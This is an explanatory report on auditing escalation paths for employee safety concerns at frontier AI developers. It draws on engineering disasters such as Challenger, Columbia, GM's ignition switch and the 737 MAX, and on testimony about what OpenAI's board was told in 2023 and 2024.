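# Auditing escalation paths for staff safety concerns at AI developers

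## What an escalation audit has to establish

An escalation audit examines how warnings about danger travel inside an organisation. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Warnings at these companies come mostly from researchers and engineers. The auditor has to establish whether each warning reaches someone with the authority to act on it, and whether that person then makes a decision about it.

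A safety concern is a good-faith report that a model, test, safeguard or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Its escalation path consists of the people and bodies it passes through. A company's internal channels are the ways it provides for staff to raise a concern, including managers, compliance teams, hotlines and board committees.

### Why insiders see it first

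People outside an AI developer learn about a model by using it and by reading what the developer publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing detail is confidential for good reasons. A model can also do harm while the company uses it only internally, before any outsider can try it. An engineer might learn that a colleague ran a biological-weapons test on the wrong version of a model, but outsiders could not detect the mistake from the published score.

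In a 2024 index cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they mitigate risks. That same year, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and confidentiality agreements kept staff from sharing it. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since added duties, but an employee is still likely to be the first person to see a problem.

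### Concerns and misconduct reports

Ordinary corporate hotlines exist to handle reports of fraud, harassment and theft. Someone alleges that a person broke a rule, and an investigator gathers facts to determine whether the allegation is true.

Safety concerns often don't involve clear misconduct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which is plainly risky but may not break any law. Many concerns are even further from misconduct. For example, two equally skilled researchers may honestly disagree about whether a test is too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. An investigator would find nobody to accuse, so the concern needs to go to someone competent to weigh the argument.

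*NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) describes how staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can formally contest an established technical, legal or policy position of the agency. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go elsewhere, normally to the inspector general. On a form, the employee sets out the existing position, the disagreement, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course, and some alternatives, and rates the issue high, medium or low on urgency, safety significance and complexity. A panel of experts with no stake in the issue reviews the argument. A senior manager then decides and gives reasons, and an employee who still disagrees can appeal.

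An AI developer could not copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) programme for staff disagreements unchanged. The NRC aims to decide a case within 135 business days, about six months, and a frontier developer can release more than one model in that time. The NRC's directive does allow faster action where safety demands it. The programme also covers only positions the agency has already settled (a separate process handles drafts), whereas a concern about a model is most useful before the release decision.

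### Confidential and anonymous reports

People who raise concerns sometimes want to keep their names private, and they can do this by reporting confidentially or anonymously. The handler of a confidential report knows who wrote it and must keep the name secret, whereas not even the handler knows who wrote an anonymous report.

The NRC's programme accepts confidential submissions but not anonymous ones, which may go to investigators instead. An employee can give an unsigned statement to a manager who agrees to act as a "surrogate submitter" and relay questions and answers. The directive warns that this protection can fail, for instance because the public may request agency records. Excluding anonymous submissions makes some sense, since a panel weighing a technical argument will have questions for its author. A two-way channel that conceals the sender's identity would solve part of that problem.

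AI staff have asked for anonymity, not just confidentiality. Hilton and colleagues wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. If a channel is confidential, the auditor has to check who saw the reporter's name, because confidentiality depends on people keeping a promise. If it is anonymous, the auditor has to check whether anyone could work out the name, which depends on how the system works and how many people could plausibly have written the report. A company that advertises an anonymous channel but runs a confidential one has misled its staff, even if every handler is discreet.

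### Who can act

A decision-maker is a person or body that can stop, delay or change the activity the concern is about, so who counts depends on the concern. A manager can order a colleague to rerun a test, but holding back a release usually takes someone more senior, such as a safety lead with real authority, an executive safety officer, the chief executive or the board.

A group's title can mislead about its authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published rules for handling severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. A concern that stops at the advisory group has reached a body that can recommend safeguards but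 not approve them. At Anthropic, some decisions must go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both must approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what already exists.

Some proposals extend the path beyond the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about evaluators placed inside developers, suggests that serious findings go first to a designated senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body if they stay unresolved, and in exceptional cases to government. The last two steps are hard to set up while such assessments remain voluntary.

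Escalation charts go out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and reassigned the duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. After a change like that, an auditor has to find out who holds the duties now and whether the staff know.

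### Seven steps and six handovers

An escalation path has seven steps: someone notices a danger, they report it, a channel receives the report, a handler sorts it, it reaches a decision-maker, the decision-maker decides, and the person who reported the danger hears back. A concern can be lost at any of the six handovers between these steps.

| Handover | How a concern dies there | Where an auditor can look |
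|---|---|---|
| Noticing to speaking | The employee has no time, expects no result or fears retaliation (any harm at work for raising a concern) | Surveys and interviews; company files hold nothing |
| Speaking to receipt | A manager hears a remark and writes nothing down | Messages, meeting notes, interviews |
| Receipt to sorting | The report sits in a queue | Dates in the intake log |
| Sorting to decision-maker | The handler files it as a personnel complaint, or a summary drains it of force | The original report beside what went upward |
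| Decision-maker to decision | Discussion continues until the release has happened | Minutes and dated decisions |
| Decision to reply | Nobody tells the person who spoke | The reply, and that person's own account |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six handovers succeeds 95% of the time. About 74% of concerns would then get through all six (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735), and roughly one in four would be lost, even though each handover usually succeeds. To get 95% of concerns through the whole path, each handover would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time. This calculation holds even if the handovers aren't independent, as long as each rate counts only the concerns that reached that handover.

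An average can hide how often the most important concerns are lost. If half of all concerns are routine and pass each of six handovers 99% of the time, while the other half threaten a launch date and pass each one 90% of the time, about 74% of all concerns get through. That includes about 94% of the routine concerns but only 53% of those that threaten a launch date.

A second channel helps less than a wholly separate path would, because a hotline and a compliance inbox usually lead to the same decision-maker, and neither helps when an employee never speaks up. If one path delivers 74% of concerns, adding a second channel that duplicates only receipt and sorting raises the total to about 81%. Two wholly separate paths, each delivering 74%, would together deliver about 93%.

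The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), an audit of an earlier version of the nuclear programme, documents losses of this kind. The auditors read five years of files and interviewed 27 staff with experience of the process. One employee never filed a dissent because a supervisor had refused them time to write it. An office director took seven months after receiving a panel's recommendations to tell the submitter the decision, against a norm of seven days. In another case, the office director accepted the recommendations but the division director responsible for carrying them out ignored them, which is a reason for an audit to check whether decisions are carried out. Only 9 of the 27 believed that the agency had directly addressed their issue.

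The first two handovers are the hardest to audit because they leave few records. Even the NRC's current directive, under which informal discussion should settle most disagreements, requires no tracking or written record of those discussions. Companies can at least make it easier to speak up. A policy update Anthropic posted in March 2026 gives employees a way to ask informally about possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Concerns can also be lost during sorting. OpenAI's governance framework lists employee escalation as one way the company detects safety incidents, and staff then assess whether the event qualifies as one. A researcher who thinks a test is too weak has no event to report, so the concern may go nowhere unless the handler knows where else to send it.

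### Existence, design and operation

For each handover, the auditor has to establish whether a procedure exists, whether it would work if people followed it as written, and whether it did work. Financial auditors have long distinguished the second property, which they call design effectiveness, from the third, which they call operating effectiveness. The US reference text is *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing listed companies' financial controls.

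Documents can show that an escalation path exists, but little more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because it refers to a Raising Concerns Policy but doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. That is a fair score for the text, but it doesn't show what happens to an employee who uses the policy.

To judge design, the auditor adds a walk-through. In a financial audit, this means following one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asking people at each important point what they think the procedure requires. In an escalation audit, the auditor follows a concern instead. The standard also requires the auditor to test whether whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to do it, which matters a good deal for technical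 warnings. A procedure that leaves a biosecurity concern with a personnel officer fails on design even if the officer answers the same day.

An auditor needs records and tests to establish that an escalation channel operates effectively. The PCAOB ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective, so an auditor can't rely only on a compliance head's assurance that the channel works. Inspection here means tracing real concerns through the files. The closest equivalent to performing the control again is submitting a simulated concern to see how people handle it. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. An auditor would want these records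 but would need the developer's cooperation to get them. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of frontier developers should have access to governance records and staff interviews.

Proving that a path works is harder than proving that it doesn't, and the accounting standard also reflects this. The difference is large for safety concerns because there are so few of them. A path that delivers only 74% of concerns will still deliver ten out of ten about one time in twenty, so a clean sample of ten is only just evidence that a path does better than that. A single serious concern that was lost is much more informative but not conclusive, because the standard allows for an effective control to fail sometimes, so the auditor has to find out why the concern was lost.

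### The decision itself

An auditor can check whether the decision-maker had the authority to decide, received the concern without it being softened, decided while the decision could still change something, and gave reasons that addressed the concern. The audit does not judge whether the final decision was right. A decision-maker can hear a concern in full, understand it and go ahead anyway, and a reasonable expert might agree. To call the decision wrong, the auditor would have to redo the technical work, probably knowing less than either side.

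An escalation path can also be deficient even if it has caused no harm. The accounting standard grades a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss an error, whether or not one has occurred. Losing a warning that later proves mistaken is likewise a failure of the path, because the next warning it loses may be correct.

In one of the cases from 2000, a former NRC employee had filed a dissent because he believed the agency's position rested on incorrect information. He told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the panel member assigned to check the calculations was in effect checking his own earlier work. If the files confirm this, the escalation path had a defect, and an auditor can report it without knowing whether the calculations were correct.

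## How engineers' warnings failed to reach decision-makers in past disasters

After a disaster, investigators can demand emails, minutes and testimony, so public inquiries describe escalation paths in far more detail than companies do. Inquiries into disasters involving two space shuttles, a family of cars and an airliner all found that employees had known about at least part of the danger beforehand. Some of their warnings never reached anyone who could act, while decision-makers received others and rejected them. An auditor needs to distinguish these two failures because a company that loses warnings has to repair its escalation path, but delivering a warning faster won't help if the decision-maker has already rejected it.

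### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint, sealed with rubber O-rings, in one of the booster rockets. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, ranked above Marshall's project managers.

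The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the day before the launch almost hour by hour. Thiokol engineers met that afternoon because the forecast was far colder than anything in their flight data. At 5:45 pm, Thiokol told Marshall by phone that the launch should be delayed. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood this as a recommendation to delay and urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz, who was on the same call, heard only questions that needed looking into.

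A second teleconference began at 8:45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data.

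Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw they weren't getting through. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the line and recommended launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't. Boisjoly had no numbers when asked to quantify his concern, and gas had leaked past O-rings on launches at both 53°F and 75°F. He had inspected the hardware and thought the 53°F leak was much worse. But with the burden of proof reversed, the lack of data about colder launches counted in favour of going ahead.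 Marshall's managers heard the full warning, and they and Thiokol's management rejected it.

Thiokol's warning never reached the top of the launch decision chain. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to take it to Aldrich. At about 11:30 pm he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but apparently neither man mentioned the O-rings. At 5 am they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the parties had resolved it, but the director was not in the decision chain. When the commission's chairman later asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known about Thiokol's objections, all four said no.

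Mulloy could point out in his defence that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, so the cold required no waiver, and that project managers routinely settled problems without telling Aldrich or Moore. Similar gaps in reporting had stopped earlier warnings. In 1985, after a seal was damaged, Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the joint, then waived it for six consecutive flights without Moore or Aldrich knowing. The booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich's office no anomaly reports about it.

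An auditor should read a company's rules on what staff must escalate and look for dangers the rules don't cover. For example, if an AI developer requires escalation only when a model crosses a capability threshold, doubts about the test itself may stay with the team that ran it.

### Vaughan's account of Challenger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the launch had followed NASA's rules, disputing the common account that they knew the danger and overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Thiokol had examined damaged O-rings and agreed that the joint was safe enough to fly. Each safe return made further damage look more ordinary, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers were asking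 everyone to abandon a judgement they had themselves helped to make, with weaker data than NASA's engineers normally expected.

Some of the testimony to the Rogers Commission supports her. Hardy said the teleconference resembled many earlier discussions of flight readiness, and even Boisjoly accepted that managers could hear an engineer out and then decide. But both Boisjoly and Lund testified that having to prove the rocket unsafe was the reverse of normal practice.

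If Vaughan is right, an auditor would have to count how often the company had made an exception to the same safety requirement, and find out whether anyone senior knew the total. Checking whether staff followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong, and replacing the managers would have achieved little.

### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, when it broke up on re-entry, killing another crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch on 16 January. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but the film didn't show whether the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit.

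The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, identified three separate requests for images:

- On 17 January the head of the group reviewing launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- On 21 January a contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration.
- Later that day Rodney Rocha emailed his managers in the engineering directorate on behalf of the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike.

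Hale and Austin both approached the Defense Department without authorisation from Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. On 22 January Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team, and has said she didn't know its members wanted images. NASA cancelled the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

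Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, and partly for that reason, shuttle managers treated it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. The team then took the cancellation as a final rejection of its own request, although Ham had partly been responding to Hale's request.

The team also heard that NASA would request images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed the images to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was bad before they could get them.

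Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He told the board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request by another route, but Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to support it. The head of the safety office, Bryan O'Connor, also heard about a possible request for images and deferred to the shuttle's managers.

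The team's analysis reached Ham without most of its caveats. At 7 am on 24 January, engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had struck and that their software had been tested only on far smaller debris. An hour later, McCormack summarised the briefing for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said nobody had found a safety-of-flight issue, and Ham concluded that the strike would mean only repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes omit the foam strike, so an auditor who relied on them would think nobody had raised it.

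In fairness to Ham, the engineers hadn't told her that the shuttle was in mortal danger. Their own analysis found no safety-of-flight issue, and on 26 January Rocha wrote to his managers accepting that conclusion. The engineers warned that they didn't know enough, and people summarizing a warning like that can easily keep the conclusion and leave out the doubt. People who test AI models often have similar doubts to report, such as when a model passes a test that may have been too weak to reveal the problem.

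### General Motors

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. Insurance Journal (2014) reported at least 13 deaths from the defect, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM hired the law firm Jenner & Block to find out why it had not recalled cars with a defective ignition switch until 2014. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a March 2005 presentation to a GM review committee. The presentation listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. The day before, GM had sent dealers a notice about the cars stalling, suggesting that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains.

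GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled but didn't class stalling as a safety problem. According to Valukas's Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), investigators in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that the airbags would fail when the key moved. Committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the money. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes the conclusion of Valukas's report that cost would have been "immaterial" if GM had categorised the fault properly.

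In 2006 the engineer who had originally approved GM's ignition switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so later investigators couldn't understand why newer cars had far fewer airbag failures. People outside GM connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. GM's staff saw a pattern of airbag failures by 2011 and suspected the switch, and the company's outside lawyers warned that it might face punitive damages. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff took the old and new switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to issue the recall.

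NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's complaint that the identity of "any actual decision-maker was impenetrable". The report also describes the "GM nod", one executive's term for everyone in a meeting nodding in agreement, which Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* highlights. The people who understood parts of the danger never put them together, and no one person had to resolve it, so nobody had to suppress a warning.

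Critics disputed this account. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that the report had left out material showing that GM's top management considered stalling to be a safety defect. Representative Diana DeGette objected in the hearing record that the report held no senior leader responsible (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). If the Center is right, at least part of the warning reached top management, and GM's problem was how its leaders responded. Jenner & Block was also GM's outside counsel, and an auditor would have to weigh that connection before relying on the report's conclusion about senior management.

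### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that people inside Boeing had raised relevant concerns years earlier.

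In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees authorised to act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about this result but didn't tell the agency. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The question reached colleagues who could answer it, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design because they assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within seconds. The simulator result had already cast doubt on that assumption.

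In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed the head of the programme to warn that overstretched workers were making mistakes, and recommended pausing production. The two men met, but the programme head, who could have stopped the production line, decided not to. After the first 737 MAX crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. The board had no committee dedicated to aircraft safety, which a Delaware court later held against it. Boeing has said that conditions at the factory didn't cause the crashes, and Pierson disagrees.

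### Matching the remedy to the break

A company that has found where a warning stopped can choose a remedy for that particular break.

| Break | Example | Did a decision-maker hear the warning? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager settles it and tells nobody above | Reinartz and Aldrich | No | Require staff to report serious disagreements upward, even resolved ones |
| It goes to someone without authority | Rocha's request for images | No | Name the right recipient, and make everyone else forward it |
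| A summary softens it | McCormack's oral briefing | In part | Send the original too, and let its author attend |
| Nobody owns it | GM's switch | No, according to Valukas | Give one person the problem and a deadline |
| The burden of proof is reversed | Thiokol's teleconference | Yes, at Marshall | Make those who want to proceed show that it is safe |
| Someone hears it and overrules it | Pierson's email | Yes | Require written reasons and allow an appeal |

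These remedies can fail if a company misjudges where warnings are being blocked. A new hotline would have done little for Boisjoly, who had already spent the evening arguing with the managers he needed to persuade. It wouldn't have helped GM's engineers much in 2005 either, because they didn't think they had a safety problem to report.

### The risk of hindsight

All these inquiries began with a disaster and worked backwards. Investigators rarely look as closely at launches that went well, although engineers may have objected to those too. Suppose, for illustration, that managers had withheld a serious warning before 90% of disasters and 60% of uneventful launches. Finding that a warning had been withheld would then raise the odds of disaster by only half (0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5). Investigators who studied only the disasters would think a withheld warning was much stronger evidence of danger than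 it was.

Hindsight also affects what witnesses say. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he wouldn't have launched Challenger if he had known about the 53°F limit. He may well have been right, but he said it after seven people had died. Records written before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence, provided the auditor reads all of them. Rocha's unsent email of 22 January makes Columbia's loss look predictable, but four days later he wrote a message accepting that the shuttle was safe to land.

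An auditor can reduce this bias by also sampling concerns about releases that went well. That kind of sample would have revealed the failure at Marshall, where Reinartz did not tell the programme's manager that a contractor had initially advised against launching. This would have been a defect in the escalation path even if Challenger had returned safely.

### Formal dissent procedures

After the Columbia disaster, NASA gave engineering and safety staff a line of authority separate from the programme managers' and wrote a formal dissent process into its management rules. An employee can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. Management must record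 its decision and reasons, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. If time is short, the two sides can argue the case orally and complete the paperwork afterwards.

Notifying a second level is meant to prevent the kind of communication failure that occurred at Marshall. A formal dissent against Mulloy's position would have gone to Reinartz, and Aldrich would have been notified. But someone would still have had to file it. Boisjoly worked for a contractor whose managers had just withdrawn their objection, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked on the teleconference whether anyone disagreed.

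O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, had deferred to the shuttle's managers in 2003. He still held the post in June 2006, when he and the chief engineer both declared the shuttle's second flight since Columbia "no-go" because foam might again break off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They put their objections on record but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight landed safely, which doesn't show that Griffin was right, but he had heard the objection before he decided.

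The NRC's expert panels are more independent than NASA's route but take longer. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, filed a dissent arguing that the plant no longer met its licence conditions on earthquakes. The panel examined his argument and explained why it disagreed, and the NRC's senior staff official rejected his appeal in 2014.

A formal right to dissent doesn't by itself make staff comfortable using it. The consultancy Behavioral Science Technology surveyed NASA's staff after Columbia and reported in 2004 that they still weren't fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. NASA had put up posters before the accident telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe, and Rocha quoted them in the email he never sent. If nobody used an AI developer's dissent procedure in a year of contested releases, the auditor should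 interview the people who disagreed and ask why they didn't file a dissent.

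## What OpenAI's board heard about safety in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so there is an unusually detailed record of how safety information did and didn't reach the board.

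The nonprofit board's job was to put the public good ahead of profit. Three directors left during 2023. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the independent directors voted to remove Altman.

The evidence varies in strength. OpenAI's announcements are documented, and sworn testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in spring 2026. Other claims rest on press reports or on one person's unsworn account. Musk runs a rival AI company, and a jury rejected his suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's shift from charity to business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

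### Toner's account

In May 2024 Toner told the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said directors therefore couldn't know how well the processes worked or what needed to change. She also said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. This was one person's account, and she gave no example of the inaccurate safety information.

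Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied to the podcast that an outside review had found that Altman's dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. He didn't say whether the information about safety processes had been accurate. He and fellow director Larry Summers wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

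Both accounts of the ChatGPT release can be true. An auditor would check whether any rule required management to tell the board about a release. If none did, Altman broke no rule, and the auditor should report that the rule was missing. Toner's claim about the safety processes is more serious, because directors who are told that a safeguard is working have little reason to check it.

Taylor also pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. That is good evidence of what staff wanted that week, but it doesn't show much about whether they felt free to criticise him. Toner said some employees feared retaliation, and that staff had heard the company would collapse without him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she had understood his return to be the best way to keep the company from falling apart.

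McCauley's testimony supported Toner's general complaint. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An auditor doesn't have to decide what Altman intended, because a board that misunderstands a safeguard can't oversee it properly, even if nobody meant to mislead it.

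### Releases without the safety board's approval

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review models before release. Auditors can check claims that a model skipped this review more easily than complaints about candour, because each approval should have a dated record.

Keach Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 about two incidents from the winter of 2022. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. In the second, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman and Brockman didn't mention this in a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway on the way out.

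The account of the hallway conversation comes from Hagey's reporting, but there is sworn testimony about the test itself. Campbell testified that GPT-4 was used in India before the safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed in June 2024 that the test had included an early version without prior review. Microsoft therefore bears at least some of the responsibility, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's directors had to hear about the test from an employee in passing.

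Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave sworn testimony about another release. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley gave similar testimony and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Altman responded in general terms on the stand, calling himself honest and saying he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations.

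David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyers' account was true. An auditor would also count the skipped review as a failure. Even a completed review may not have offered much assurance. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to a live blog of the trial by Lopatto (2026).

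### Sutskever's memo

In October 2023, according to Toner, two executives began telling directors about experiences with Altman that they hadn't previously felt comfortable sharing. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that an independent director, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots, and that he had then sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

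Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Sutskever was a director and the chief scientist. If he saw no safe way to put a complaint before the full board, a junior engineer probably wouldn't have found one.

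The memo's secrecy made it hard to check. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, thought about the safety board. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. The memo listed people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't recall discussing this with the directors. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

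Toner said the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. They had to choose between asking around to check the memo and keeping it secret. An investigator who answered only to the independent directors and routinely read the safety board's records could have checked at least the claims about skipped reviews without alerting anyone.

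Most of the memo was about Altman's conduct toward colleagues. The passage on the safety board was closer to a safety concern, but it was second-hand until Murati gave her own account under oath. At the trial, Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to safety. He said it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safely building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, according to a Reuters report carried by WEVE.

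An auditor should allow for the interests of Murati and Sutskever as witnesses, since both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever testified in 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that it had grown since he left, so damaging the company could cost him money. Days after voting to remove Altman, he had also said publicly that he regretted his part in it and joined the call for Altman's return.

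### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024, but the evidence behind them isn't public.

According to the summary, the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct didn't require it. It had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

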